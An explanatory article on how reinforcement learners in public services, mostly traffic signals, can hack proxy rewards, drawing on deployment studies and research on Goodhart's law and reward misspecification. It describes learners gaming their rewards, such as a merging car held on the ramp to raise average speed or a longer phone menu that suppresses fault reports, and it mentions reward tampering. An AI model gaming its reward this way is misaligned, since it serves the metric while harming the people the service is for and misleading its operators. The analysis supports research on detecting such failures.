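# How failures of deployed reinforcement learners that optimise proxy metrics are detected and corrected

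## What is a deployed reinforcement learner, and what is a proxy metric?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called a reinforcement learner, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most of a numerical reward. The method became known through programs that play games, and a few public bodies now use it to run part of a service, mostly road traffic. Whoever sets up the program has to choose the number it will increase. What the public wants from a road or a tax office does not come as a number, so the operator picks a proxy metric, something countable that usually moves with what the public wants, such as average vehicle speed or the money that audits recover. The metric can rise while the service gets worse, and because the operator also watches that metric, the decline can continue for a long time before anyone confirms it.

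Few failures of this sort have been documented in public services, partly because few services run a reinforcement learner. Much of the evidence comes from simulations, commercial products that learn from their users, and public forecasting systems that are not reinforcement learners but share some of their weaknesses.

### States, actions and rewards at one junction

A reinforcement learner might control the traffic lights at a junction. Every ten seconds it receives the *state*, a description of how many vehicles are standing in each lane and which lights are green. It then picks an *action*, either keeping the current green light or changing it. Ten seconds later it receives a *reward*, here minus the number of vehicles standing still, so an empty junction scores 0 and a queue of twelve scores −12. The rule it uses to choose an action from the state is called the *policy*, and is usually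 a neural network.

The learner's task is to maximise the rewards it collects over time, with later rewards counting for less. This total is the *discounted return*:

$$G_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \dots = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k r_{t+k+1}$$

Here *r* is the reward at each step and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer sets. Suppose the main road has a green light and a few cars are waiting on the side street. Holding the green brings rewards of −4, −6 and −9 over three steps as the side queue grows. Changing the lights at once brings −7, −4 and −3, because the changeover briefly stops all traffic before both queues clear. If the rewards are the same after that, a discount factor of 0.9 gives returns of −16.7 for holding and −13.0 for changing, so the better policy changes the lights. With a discount factor of 0.1, the returns are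 −4.7 and −7.4, so the better policy holds the green.

The choice of discount factor therefore determines whose delay matters. Even at 0.9, a queue that forms ten minutes from now carries about 0.2% of the weight of a queue now. Interconnects' *Designing Societally Beneficial Reinforcement Learning Systems*, a summary of a policy paper, lists the choice of time horizon among the main design risks because a system can defer harms until they no longer count towards its return.

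A *bandit* (short for multi-armed bandit, named after the slot machine) is a simpler method that also learns from rewards which option to choose. It considers only the immediate reward of each choice, not how the choice changes later states. Both methods have to balance exploiting the option that has given the best rewards so far with exploring the others.

Training a traffic policy means running the junction repeatedly, nearly always in a simulator, and shifting the policy towards actions that led to better returns. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections* (2026) does this for the green times of one urban junction, using real demand profiles, and notes that the simulation omits the effect on neighbouring junctions. The policy therefore receives no penalty for pushing a queue one block down the road. *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning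 based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (2026) reports that a policy using the eight-phase signal structure of real controllers cut average delay in simulation by 11–32%, depending on the movement, compared with a well-tuned conventional system. The paper still lists robustness to changing demand among the obstacles to field use.

### The proxy metric and the true objective

The count of stationary vehicles is a *proxy metric*, the measurable quantity that the system's reward is based on. The *true objective* is what the people responsible want from the junction, which presumably includes safe crossings for pedestrians, punctual buses and tolerable air, none of which the count measures. *Reward hacking* is behaviour that improves the proxy metric without serving the true objective, or while damaging it.

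Operators have good reasons to use proxies anyway. *Beyond Ads* (Henderson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) surveys where bandits, reinforcement learning and related methods might serve government. It warns against the "advertisement fallacy", the habit of carrying methods over from online advertising as if a public agency had the same kind of feedback. An advertiser learns quickly whether somebody clicked, but a tax authority learns what a taxpayer owed only by auditing, and the US Internal Revenue Service audits between 0.5% and 1.1% of individual returns a year. Brazil's federal anti-corruption auditors can take years to finish an audit of a local government, so they must choose next year's targets before they have this year's results. Some measurements are also unreliable. Two health inspectors can give the same restaurant very different scores, and a learner that uses those scores may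 send inspectors wherever the strictest ones already work. Some things that matter to people are not recorded in any data, such as a parent no longer letting a child walk to school.

Agencies also want several things at once. The tax authority has to recover money and also estimate how much tax goes unpaid nationally, and auditing only the likeliest cheats gives a poor sample for the estimate. Henderson and colleagues write one possible compromise as

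$$\min \Big( \text{regret}(t) + \alpha \sum_{\tau} |\hat{\mu}_\tau - \mu_\tau| \Big)$$

where regret is the reward lost by comparison with the best possible choice of audits, the second term adds up the yearly errors in the population estimate, and α sets how much the errors matter. Nothing in the mathematics supplies α. Somebody at the agency has to choose it.

The best-documented public deployment shows the same thing on a motorway. Since 8 March 2024 a learned policy has set the variable speed limits on 17 miles of Interstate 24 near Nashville, Tennessee, where overhead signs slow drivers down before they reach a queue. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Deployment and Assessment of a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-Based Variable Speed Limit*, describe the design. The state for each of the 67 sign gantries consists of the speed and density of traffic at two nearby sensors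 plus the limit chosen for the next gantry downstream. The action is a limit of 30, 40, 50, 60 or 70 miles per hour. The reward is a weighted sum,

$$r = w_a r_a + w_s r_s + w_m r_m$$

whose adaptability term penalises a high limit in congestion, whose safety term favours a smooth series of reductions ahead of a queue, and whose mobility term favours high limits when the road is clear.

The reward does not include crashes, although preventing them is much of the system's purpose, because they are too rare to learn from. The system made about 34 million decisions in its first six months, while the corridor had roughly 42 recorded crashes a month, or about one for every 130,000 decisions. The operator instead uses crash counts as an *outcome metric*, a measure that is closer to the true objective but is kept out of the reward and used only for checking.

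Checking the effect on crashes is slow and leaves room for argument. The abstract of the Nashville paper reports a 26% lower crash rate. In the paper's monthly counts, crashes fell 14% at times when the signs were lowering the speed limit, compared with times in the year before launch when they would have done so, and rose 12% at other times. The 26% matches the gap between those two figures. Total crashes barely changed, although traffic rose 6.6%. The counts also combine months under the learned policy with months under the earlier rule-based algorithm.

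In *Evaluating the Impacts of I-24 Smart Corridor Strategies*, a study funded by the road's operator, Gu and Han (2025) estimated that secondary crashes (those that follow from an earlier crash) fell by 13.8%, compared with the 50% reported by Zhang and colleagues. They also found that peak congestion now starts 20–30 minutes earlier and lasts 30–60 minutes longer, probably because of the signs' cautious settings. They evaluated the signs as a whole and not the algorithm, so the added congestion can't be attributed to the learned policy. These results were not available until October 2025, more than two years after the signs went live.

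Even a direct measure of the system's performance depends on which sensors are used. The signs gave a correct warning of slow traffic 98.0% of the time according to the roadside radar that also feeds the policy, but 88.6% of the time according to a much finer camera network along four miles of the road. The lower figure still beat the older algorithm's 74.4%, so the policy seems to be an improvement, though a smaller one than the radar data suggested.

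### Live learners, fixed policies and retrained predictors

The Nashville system does not keep learning in service, although the term "deployed reinforcement learning" suggests that it would. Engineers trained it on a simulated seven-mile stretch with eight gantries, froze the result and installed it. It is therefore a *fixed policy*. It responds to traffic every 30 seconds, but its rule for responding changes only when people release a new version. By December 2024 they had put 16 software releases through testing, including refinements of the algorithm.

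A fixed policy fails when the road differs from the simulator, whether from the start or after later changes, and it repeats the same mistake every day. In a harmless example from Nashville, training assumed that all gantries were alike, but six in each direction have a lower legal maximum, and the policy kept choosing limits that were too high for them. Hand-written safety guards corrected the output. Across all gantries, the guards left the policy's choice unchanged in 81% of westbound and 87% of eastbound decisions; the abstract's figure of "up to 98%" excludes the gantries with the lower maximum. The engineers could foresee a wrong speed limit and write a rule against it. A flaw in the reward is harder to guard against, because the deployed policy will act on it without breaking any rule.

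A *live learner* keeps updating its policy from data it gathers while deployed. It can adapt to a new housing estate or a closed bridge without a new release. It can also find a way to hack its reward that never came up in testing, and each success reinforces that behaviour. When the reward depends on people, the learner may change them too. For some sensitive areas, Interconnects' *Constructing Axes for Reinforcement Learning Policy* suggests an intermediate approach of learning from logged data and updating the policy occasionally, which slows the feedback enough for someone to inspect it.

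A deployed learner can also get stuck on a poor choice. Henderson and colleagues describe an environmental agency choosing which factories to inspect. Factory *j* pollutes more than factory *i* in infinitely many rounds, yet the share of rounds in which inspectors visit *i* approaches 1 and the share for *j* approaches 0. The learner found violations at *i* early on, keeps finding some, and never gathers the data that would reveal its mistake. The obvious remedy is to explore more, but that means using scarce inspections on sites that look clean.

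A *retrained predictor* is a forecasting model that takes no actions and earns no reward, so it is not a reinforcement learner. People act on its forecasts, their actions produce new records, and engineers refit the model on those records. It typically fails in much the same way as the stuck inspector: officials keep returning to the same places because their visits there generate the data used to refit the model. Since there is no reward function to repair, the remedy has to lie in how the agency collects its data and what staff do with the forecast.

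### Where such systems serve the public

Most crime-forecasting tools are retrained predictors. They estimate where police will record crime, and commanders decide how to respond. Journalists often confuse them with reinforcement learners because both involve feedback.

Traffic signal control is the closest thing to an established use of actual reinforcement learning, but the evidence is thin. In Highways News' *Three years of developing AI for traffic signals*, the British company Vivacity Labs reported in 2021 that one learned policy, trained in simulation, had controlled five junctions in Greater Manchester at once, and that another junction was running unsupervised from 7am to 7pm. The company claimed journey times up to 30% shorter. Connecting Cambridgeshire, a local programme that hosted later trials, reports more modest results. The system matched the existing MOVA controller on vehicle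 congestion, with gains for pedestrians and cyclists. The programme's page is undated, so it is unclear whether the system is still in use. Vivacity's phrase "adapting automatically" describes a policy reacting to traffic, and its account gives no sign that the policy kept learning after deployment. *The Real Deal* (Chen, Fang and Sadeh, 2022), written a year after the Manchester report, states that reinforcement-learning signal controllers "have never been deployed", so even specialists who look for such trials can evidently miss them.

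Calling a deployed system "AI" does not establish that it is a reinforcement learner. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *A Real-Time AI-Assisted Traffic Signal Control System in San Anselmo, California* (2026) describes a controller that went live in August 2025. The controller runs up to ten traffic simulations a second and picks the best of the permitted signal plans. This is a search through forecasts, and the description does not mention learning from reward. Beijing Daily's *北京19个路口上线AI红绿灯，拥堵指数下降约19%* (2026) reports AI signals at 19 junctions in the city's Haidian district, where a large model generates about 200 timing plans within 50 seconds. It does not mention reinforcement learning either. As evidence of success at 13 of the junctions, it cites a rise of about 21% in average speed and a fall of about 19% in a congestion index. Both measures are proxies, whatever technique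 the system uses.

Outside traffic control, public-sector reinforcement learning consists mostly of bandits and proposed systems. Henderson and colleagues report that one public health jurisdiction used a bandit to allocate COVID-19 tests among neighbourhoods, and that its reward was the number of infections found. The jurisdiction preferred the bandit to more elaborate methods partly because it was easier to validate. The tax-audit bandit was a modelling exercise.

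### Failure, harm, detection and correction

A *failure* is a period in which a system's behaviour worsens results on the true objective while its metric holds steady or improves. Broken sensors and software crashes are different problems, and usually more visible. *Harm* is the resulting loss to people, which can be too small for any one person to have much reason to complain. If the junction makes 3,000 pedestrians a day each wait 20 seconds longer, they lose nearly 17 hours a day in total.

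*Detection* happens when someone establishes that the harm is occurring, which may be long after the first complaint. The *detection delay* is the time from the start of the harm to its detection. A *guardrail metric* can shorten this delay. It is a measure with a set limit, such as a maximum wait at the pedestrian crossing, and breaching that limit stops or reverses a change.

*Correction* is any change that ends the harm. Engineers may rewrite the reward and retrain the learner, or they may perform a *rollback*, which replaces the current policy with an earlier one. The safest choice is a *trusted policy*, an older or simpler one that people have checked and found acceptable. Nashville's rule-based algorithm could be one. If engineers switch the learner off, a *fallback* such as a fixed timetable runs the traffic lights. *Abandonment* is the organisation's decision to stop developing or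 using the system because of its harms. All of these need somebody with the authority to act and something workable to return to. A city that has let its timetables go out of date and lost the engineers who could write new ones is partway to *lock-in*, where a harmful system can no longer be corrected in practice.

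## Why does a metric that tracks the goal stop tracking it?

An operator usually picks a proxy metric because it moved with the true objective in past records. Those records come from a time when nobody was trying hard to raise the metric, but a reinforcement learner is trained to raise it. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it for control. This is *Goodhart's law*, and its popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

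In a small invented example, a council has ten road crews. It sends *a* of them to fill potholes and *b* to clear drains. The true value of their work is √a + √b, so each extra crew on a job adds less than the one before. The council counts only the pothole work, so the proxy metric is *a*. At the start, one crew fills potholes, four clear drains and five are idle.

| Pothole crews (the proxy) | Drain crews | True value |
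|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3.00 |
| 6 | 4 | 4.45 |
| 8 | 2 | 4.24 |
| 9 | 1 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

A learner rewarded for *a* first puts the idle crews to work, which raises the value from 3 to 4.45, close to the maximum of 4.47 that the council would get from five crews on each job. The learner's reward still rises with each further pothole crew, but those crews have to come from the drains, so the value falls to 3.16 as the metric climbs to 10. About two-thirds of that loss comes when the last crew leaves the drains, so someone checking the drains when half of those crews had moved would find little wrong.

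### Four mechanisms

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways a metric can stop tracking a goal. These failures often occur together.

*Regressional* failure comes from noise. Suppose a city tries 50 timing plans for its traffic lights, each for a week, and keeps the one with the shortest average delay. The winner probably is a good plan, but it probably also had a quiet week. In the simplest model the metric equals the goal plus a random error,

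$$M = G + \varepsilon$$

and if the real differences between plans vary as much as the luck of the week does (both following a normal distribution), the city should expect only half of the winner's measured advantage to last. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems in the theory of agents, treats this as the easiest mechanism to beat, since Bayes' rule tells the city how far to discount the result. Discounting makes the forecast honest, though if every plan had equally noisy data it leaves the same plan in first place.

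The damage depends on how large the metric's errors can get. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds only a very weak effect when the errors follow a normal distribution. When very large errors are common enough (a power-law distribution with a thicker tail than the goal's), the metric and the goal become negatively correlated among the top scores. In the traffic trial, a plan tested in a week when a broken detector registered no queue would score better than every plan that worked.

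*Extremal* failure happens when optimisation pushes the metric beyond the range in which its relationship to the goal was observed. An emergency call centre might find that, among calls of two to five minutes, shorter calls go with faster help. If it then rewards ever shorter calls, the benefit may level off outside the range of the old data. At thirty seconds, the handler may not have time to take the address, in which case shorter calls go with slower help. The road crews fail in a similar way, because the link between pothole work and total value changes when the idle crews run out.

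*Causal* failure occurs when someone acts on a metric that is only correlated with the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of two school tests whose scores are correlated. If a teacher trains pupils in test-taking, scores on both can rise, but a score on one then predicts the other less well. Gao, Schulman and Hilton's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes the same problem in training language models. Informative answers tend to be long, so a learned reward may favour length, and training then produces longer answers that are no better.

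*Adversarial* failure involves other people with goals of their own. In the standard example, which Manheim and Garrabrant call "supposed" history, a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India led people to breed cobras for the reward. Whether or not it happened, the incentive is easy to understand. A reinforcement learner rewarded on the metric can learn to do much the same by trial and error, without any intention to cheat.

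### When is a proxy safe to maximise?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked whether a proxy can be good enough that raising it never makes things worse. They call two reward functions *hackable* if there are two policies, π and π′, that they rank in opposite orders:

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

where *J* is a policy's expected return. If no such pair of policies exists, the rewards are *unhackable*.

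In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot's only options for each room are to clean it or not. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it scores cleaning the attic (true value 1) above cleaning the other two rooms (true value 2). A proxy can also fail by ignoring differences in the rooms' importance. Counting cleaned rooms works when the attic, bedroom and kitchen are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, but fails when the kitchen is worth 3, because the count scores the attic and bedroom, worth 2.5 together, above the kitchen alone.

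The safe cases disappear once policies can include chance. Under the proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom, a robot that cleans only the attic, on 60% of days, scores 0.6 on both the proxy and the true reward. A robot that cleans the attic on 50% of days and the kitchen every day scores 0.5 on the proxy but 1.5 on the true reward, so the proxy ranks the worse robot higher. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all policies, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives all policies the same score. This is because expected return is a weighted sum of how often a policy takes each action in each state. Outside those two cases, some small change in those frequencies will raise one reward's sum and lower the other's.

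The same result holds for policies that already score close to the maximum on the proxy, so considering only those doesn't help. If an agency instead chooses from a finite set of policies, say twelve fixed timetables, there is always an informative and unhackable proxy that differs from the true ranking. But to recognise it, the agency would have to know a good deal about how the true objective ranks the timetables, which it didn't know to begin with.

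Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that this standard is strict. A proxy can be hackable without leading to any hacking in practice. The definition also counts policies that do badly on the proxy but very well on the true goal, such as that of a dishwashing robot that happens to solve climate change, and training on the proxy is unlikely to find these policies.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, in *Correlated Proxies* (2024), propose a definition of reward hacking closer to what an operator would worry about. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under some base policy, such as ordinary human driving, and reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts this definition and describes it as the less strict of the two.

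Whether this counts as reward hacking depends on the baseline. If the baseline is the council's original allocation, sending all ten crews to the potholes doesn't count, because it delivers 3.16, which is more than the original 3. A council that compares the service only with its state before launch would therefore record a success, even though the crews now deliver 29% less than they did at the peak.

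### What happens to the things a metric leaves out

Drain clearing in the example falls to zero. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a general version of this result for a model in which people value several attributes of the world, limited resources force trade-offs between them, and the proxy covers only some of them. If optimisation settles at a final state in this model, every omitted attribute is at its lowest possible value. If any drain clearing remained in the example, the learner could score higher by cutting it slightly and spending the savings on potholes, so optimisation would not have settled.

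That result alone doesn't establish harm, since the gains elsewhere might outweigh the loss. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore add the condition that, for any level of true value, the set of feasible states at least that good is *compact*. Loosely, this means that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either infeasible or worse than that level. The condition tends to hold when further improvements bring smaller benefits and use more resources. Maximising the proxy then eventually pushes the true value below any given level, as long as some omitted attribute can fall far enough.

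A calculation about a hypothetical content recommender illustrates the model. People value four things: advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The proxy includes only two of them. Whichever two the designer picks, true value rises at first as the recommender optimises the proxy, then levels off and falls below where it began.

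Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, argues that compactness is the wrong condition. It is too weak, because the theorem guarantees harm only if omitted attributes can fall far enough, and in practice a floor may stop them. In the road crew example, the council can't assign fewer than zero crews to drains, so the value stops falling at 3.16, still above its starting point. Compactness is also too strong, because it excludes every measure of value that has a lower limit, and a proxy can do harm even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

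Neth offers two replacements. *Minimal Balance* holds when the best achievable state keeps at least one omitted attribute above its minimum. Maximising the proxy then can't reach that state. The council meets this condition because its best plan has five crews on drains. *Actual Balance* is a stronger condition. It holds when some omitted attribute is above its minimum today and every achievable state in which that attribute hits its minimum is worse than today's. Maximising the proxy is then guaranteed to eventually leave people worse off than they started. The council doesn't meet this condition from its original allocation, but it would if it began with three crews on each job. That allocation is worth 3.46, and no plan without drain clearing is worth more than 3.16.

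Staff can at least discuss whether Actual Balance holds by asking whether losing a given thing entirely would be worse than the current situation. Neither condition can be used to predict how soon the harm will arrive. Neth acknowledges that the results concern the long run, and that estimating the speed would require assumptions about how the system optimises.

A proxy can also fail when it rewards the right outcome but gives a little credit for a step towards it. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses a model in which reaching the goal gives a large reward *M*, after which the agent spends a long time in an ordinary state before it can try again. If the proxy gives just *M*/20 for each step spent at an intermediate stage, the best policy is to stay there. With *M* at 100 and thirty steps between successes, staying yields 5 per step, compared with about 3.3 for pursuing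 the goal. An employment service that rewards job placements and adds a small bonus for each week on a training course could keep people on courses for the same reason.

### Why the true reward rises before it falls

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains geometrically why performance on the goal can rise and then fall as a policy is optimised for a proxy. Each policy corresponds to a point whose coordinates record how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. The possible points form a solid with flat faces. Because expected return is a weighted sum of the coordinates, each reward function corresponds to a direction through the solid, and a policy scores higher the further its point lies in that direction.

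Training on the proxy moves the policy's point roughly in the proxy's direction. While the point is inside the solid, the true return also rises if the angle between the proxy's direction and the true reward's direction is less than 90 degrees. Eventually the point reaches a face and has to slide along it in a direction that still raises the proxy but may lower the true return. The point turns again at later faces, and each turn may also lead to a lower true return. This risk is smaller when the angle between the two rewards is small, and it grows as training continues.

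The council's budget acts like one of these faces. The learner reaches it with six crews on potholes and four on drains, where moving another crew from drains to potholes would add 0.20 and subtract 0.27. If the council had started with six crews on drains, the idle crews would have run out with four on potholes and six on drains, and the next transfer would still have been an improvement. Harm can therefore begin when the learner reaches a limit, but it doesn't always.

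Karwowski and colleagues tested how often a metric stops tracking the goal in small artificial environments, including grids of up to 14 by 14 squares and randomly generated problems with up to 512 states. They drew pairs of random reward functions, blended them to obtain proxies at different distances from the true reward, and trained on each proxy with increasing intensity. Across 30,400 data points, the true return rose and then fell in 19.3% of experiments. This suggests that the pattern isn't limited to a few contrived examples. But the 19.3% counts drops of any size, and nobody designed the rewards to be sensible, so it is little evidence of how often a real traffic controller would fail.

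Drops were less severe for learners with short time horizons, although a short horizon can also cause problems, as at the junction. Karwowski and colleagues also cite Gao, Schulman and Hilton, who found a similar curve in language models. The curve was less pronounced when the learned reward came from a larger model or more data. Karwowski and colleagues use the geometry to derive a rule for stopping training early and a way to train against many plausible rewards at once.

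### When the system changes its own data

The council's count of pothole crews is accurate throughout, but it fails because it omits the drains. A metric can also fail because the system's actions change the data the operator uses to compute it.

Suppose a town has 100 street faults a week and residents report 60% of them. A learner schedules repairs and routes calls to the fault line, and its reward is minus the number of reports. Faster repairs would cut faults to 80 and reports to 48. A longer telephone menu would leave all 100 faults in place but discourage callers, cutting reports to 40. The learner chooses the menu because it gives the higher reward.

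Manheim and Garrabrant class this kind of intervention as causal failure, which can occur even when the model is correct at the start. In their example, a planner sites windmills using wind-speed records, but enough windmills in one area alter the wind, so the records no longer describe conditions there. *Reward tampering*, in which a system interferes with the sensors or memory that produce its reward, is a more direct version. Skalse and colleagues treat it as a special case of reward hacking. They consider the line between tampering and *reward gaming*, in which a system earns an undeserved reward without tampering, somewhat imprecise. The telephone menu illustrates this imprecision because it corrupts the signal without tampering with any equipment.

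Actions can also affect which facts get recorded. The environmental agency that kept inspecting the wrong factory had this problem, and so does a police force whose patrols generate the crime records used for its next forecast. *On Goodhart's law* suggests, based on a very basic mathematical model, that negative correlation between metric and goal may affect essentially any algorithm that modifies a complex environment, with or without machine learning.

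Testing in a simulator may miss all of this. If the town's simulator assumes that residents always report 60% of faults, the longer menu brings no benefit there, so training gives the policy no reason to use it. Once in service, a fixed policy could still discourage callers by accident, but a policy that kept learning would receive a higher reward each time it did so, and would do it more. The town couldn't detect the problem from the reports alone, because a successful repair programme would also reduce them. To tell the difference, it would have to send someone to count all the faults on randomly chosen streets, reported or not.

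## What goes wrong when the metric measures traffic?

A simulator, unlike a real road, lets researchers calculate the true objective for every policy a learner produces. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) relied on this in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, one of the first systematic experiments on reward hacking. They trained reinforcement learners on deliberately flawed rewards, then scored the finished policies on the true rewards.

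### Nine flawed rewards

The experiments used four simulated environments. In one, the learner drives some of the cars on a highway while a standard model of human driving controls the rest. In another, it tightens or loosens social distancing rules during an epidemic in a population based on Austin, Texas. In the third, it chooses insulin doses for a patient with type 1 diabetes, and in the fourth, it flies a plane in the Atari game Riverraid.

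Pan and colleagues wrote nine flawed proxies and sorted the flaws into three kinds. In a *misweighting* error, the proxy includes the right factors but gives them the wrong importance, as when a reward counts both commute time and harsh acceleration but penalises the acceleration too lightly. In an *ontological* error, the proxy measures a concept by the wrong quantity, such as congestion by average speed instead of commute time. In a *scope* error, the proxy measures the right quantity over too small an area or too short a period. Their example is a city that monitors speeds only on its highways and so pushes congestion onto local streets.

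| Environment | Kind of error | Flaw in the proxy | Did true reward fall? | Was there a sudden shift? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Misweighting | Acceleration penalised too lightly | No | No |
| Traffic | Misweighting | Lane changes penalised too lightly | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Ontological | Average speed replaces commute time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Scope | Speed monitored only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
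| Epidemic | Misweighting | Illness penalised too lightly | No | No |
| Epidemic | Ontological | Political cost left out | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Misweighting | Smooth movement given too little weight | No | No |
| Riverraid | Ontological | Penalty for shooting added | No | No |
| Diabetes | Ontological | Health risk replaces cost of treatment | Yes | No |

Pan and colleagues trained neural networks of different sizes on each proxy. The largest had between 100 and 10,000 times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) as the smallest, depending on the environment. For five of the nine proxies, the larger networks did worse on the true reward. In four of those five, the true reward dropped suddenly when networks passed a certain size and the policy switched to a different kind of behaviour. Pan and colleagues call this a *phase transition*. Results from smaller networks may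 therefore not predict what a larger one will do.

Other improvements had similar effects. In the first Riverraid case, which counts as a "no" in the table, longer training first raised the true reward and then lowered it. In the traffic simulator, letting the learner choose its acceleration more precisely left the proxy roughly unchanged but reduced the true reward. More infection testing did the same in the epidemic, though only slightly. An operator would see all these changes as upgrades. A city that buys better sensors or a larger network without changing the reward could therefore turn a tolerable policy into a harmful one.

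Pan and colleagues chose the flaws themselves, so five out of nine does not estimate the failure rate of real systems. Two of the five also count as failures only under a debatable true objective. The larger epidemic policies imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. They scored badly because the true reward also included the political cost of imposing restrictions before people see signs of infection. The larger diabetes policies lowered the patient's risk but used more insulin, so they did worse only for a patient who cares most about the total bill. Many people would call both of these good policies, but what happened on the highway is harder to defend.

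### The car that never merges

In the third traffic case, cars join a highway from a ramp, and the learner controls some of them. The true objective is short commutes without much acceleration, but the proxy replaces commute time with average speed. Smaller policies merged their cars, which slowed the highway traffic a little, while larger ones kept their cars stopped on the ramp. Average speed rose because the cars on the highway greatly outnumbered those on the ramp and no longer had to slow down for merging cars. But the average commute became much longer because the stopped cars made no progress.

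An invented example with 20 cars shows how the two averages come apart. If the learner holds one car on the ramp and the other 19 drive at 30 metres per second, the average speed is 28.5. If it lets the car in and all 20 drive at 27 metres per second, the average is 27, so the proxy favours holding the car. But suppose the cars have 900 metres to travel, and the held car waits 270 seconds before driving, for a total of 300. The average travel time is then

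$$\frac{19 \times 30 + 300}{20} = 43.5 \text{ seconds}$$

compared with 33.3 seconds if everyone drives at 27. The 19 drivers save about a minute between them, and the driver on the ramp loses nearly four and a half minutes.

Holding a car is sometimes the right choice. In this example, a wait of up to about 67 seconds would also reduce the average travel time, and the traffic lights on some motorway ramps work on this principle. But a stationary car lowers the average speed by the same amount whether it has been there for ten seconds or an hour, so the proxy gives the learner no reason ever to let it go.

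Choosing a proxy that correlates with the true objective does not reliably prevent reward hacking. Pan and colleagues compared proxy and true rewards over 30 simulated runs of each policy, once very early in training and once when the policy had reached its best proxy score. In most cases the correlation was strongly positive at both points, though weaker after training, and reward hacking still occurred. The correlation was measured across runs of one policy, so it need not hold across the different policies the learner searches through.

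Only the merge case had a negative correlation, so a correlation check would have exposed the problem to anyone able to measure commute times. Across the experiments, the pairs with very high correlations showed no hacking, and the negatively correlated pair showed the most. Correlation is therefore useful evidence about a proxy, but a positive correlation doesn't make the proxy safe. Pan and colleagues also tested automatic detectors for harmful policies, with uneven results.

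### Whom a traffic signal's reward leaves out

*A Survey on Traffic Signal Control Methods* (2019) describes the total travel time of all vehicles as the ultimate objective of signal control, but hard to use as a reward. One difficulty is that a trip's travel time is known only when the trip ends, and by then the lights along the route have changed many times. Designers therefore reward the learner for something that sensors near the junction can measure immediately.

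The simplest choice is *queue length*, the number of vehicles waiting on all the approaches. According to the survey, minimising this is equivalent to minimising total travel time. Even so, the total says nothing about how drivers share the waiting. The junction described earlier had this kind of reward, minus one for every stationary vehicle at each ten-second step, and a discount factor of 0.9. Suppose a single car is waiting on the side street, and changing the lights would stop six cars on the main road for two steps. Changing them costs at least 6 + 0.9 × 6 = 11.4. Leaving the car there forever costs

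$$1 + 0.9 + 0.9^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1 - 0.9} = 10$$

so the best policy never gives it a green light, provided that the main road stays busy and no second car pulls up behind. With a discount factor of 0.99 the cost of leaving it there rises to 100, and the car gets its turn.

A common variant squares the queue. The version in *Assessment of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Modal Urban Traffic Control* (2020) adds up all the queues before squaring, so it still makes no difference which street they are on, and the squaring does not protect whoever is worst off.

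*Waiting time* handles the lone car better, because the penalty grows as long as the car stands there. But if the clock restarts whenever a car creeps forward, drivers in a slow-moving queue appear to wait much less than they do.

*Pressure* is the difference between how full a junction's incoming and outgoing lanes are, added up over every movement traffic can make. It discourages the learner from sending cars into a street that is already full, which a reward based only on local queues would allow. But a nearly empty side street adds very little pressure, so the learner can still keep its few drivers waiting in favour of a busy main road.

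*Throughput*, the number of vehicles that get through, does not count anyone who is not moving. *Assessment of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning Traffic Signal Control* (2020) compared rewards in simulation and found that throughput did badly even for drivers. The table gives the average wait per vehicle under a throughput reward and under one based on stopped time.

| Demand | Wait with stopped-time reward | Wait with throughput reward |
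|---|---|---|
| Low | 6.6 seconds | 28.0 seconds |
| Medium | 11.9 seconds | 51.2 seconds |
| High | 26.3 seconds | 55.7 seconds |

At low and medium demand, drivers waited more than four times as long under the throughput reward, compared with about twice as long at high demand. This is probably because every car gets through eventually when the junction has spare capacity, so the hourly count barely changes whether drivers wait seven seconds or 28. In the same comparison, rewards based on changes in delay were among the worst performers, although seven earlier studies had favoured them.

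Some designers build the neglect of side streets into the reward. *Human-Centric Traffic Signal Control for Equity* (2026) describes a reward from Hu and Li (2024) with six components, one of which is a "minor street phase penalty". Going by the name, it penalises the learner for giving the side street a green light. That may be sensible on a road where a few side-street cars keep interrupting heavy traffic, but it means the designer has decided in advance that side-street drivers' time is worth less.

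Rewards for traffic signal control rarely take pedestrians into account. Only 2 of the 44 studies reviewed in *Human-Centric Traffic Signal Control for Equity* included ways of travelling other than vehicles, such as walking. One of the rewards it describes counts delayed travellers, whether they are in cars, on public transport or on foot. Counting travellers also corrects a less obvious problem with counting vehicles, which gives a bus with forty passengers the same weight as a car with one.

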